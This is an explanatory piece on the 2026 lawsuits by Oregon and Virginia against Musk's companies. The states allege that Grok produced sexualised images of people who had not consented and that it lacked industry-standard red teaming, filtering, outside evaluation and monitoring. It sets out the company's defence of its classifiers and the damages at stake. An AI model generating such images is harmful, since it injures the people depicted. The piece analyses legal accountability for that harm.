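Oregon and Virginia are using older laws to argue that Grok's safeguards were inadequate. On 23 November 2026, the two US states filed separate but similar suits against several of Musk's companies, including SpaceX and X Corp. Both suits rely on consumer-protection statutes, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

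These statutes don't require a review before release, so the states argue that the companies misled their customers. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexualised images of people who had not consented. Virginia's attorney general also alleges that they "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win new users.

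In its complaint, Oregon describes four practices as standard in the industry: red teaming before release, filters on prompts and outputs, evaluation by outsiders, and monitoring after launch. It alleges that Grok lacked adequate versions of these. Oregon should find it easier to prove that red teaming and filtering were standard than that outside evaluation was. OpenAI and Google have published accounts of red teaming and filtering for their image tools, and xAI mentioned filters in its own assessment. But much of the outside testing that AI companies describe concerns weapons, hacking and misaligned models, so the defendants could reasonably dispute that it was standard for photo editors in 2025.

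SpaceXSI replies that classifiers screen every prompt and output. In a statement quoted in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026), the company also called CSAM "abhorrent", said that nonconsensual explicit images of real people had no place on Grok, and urged the authorities to prosecute people who try to make such material.

The company's reply about its classifiers and Oregon's accusation could both be true, because classifiers can screen every picture and still miss violations. To answer Oregon, the company would need to state what share of violations the classifiers caught, which rules they enforced, and when it switched them on. If it tightened them in January 2026, their performance after that would be poor evidence about the product it offered in December 2025.

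No court has ruled on the claims. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Ten thousand violations would bring it to $25 million, and counting every sexualised image could bring it to billions of dollars. Both states also want stronger safeguards on Grok. If a judge ordered red teaming before each new image feature, the company would have to check for sexual abuse before release, which SB 53 does not require of any developer.
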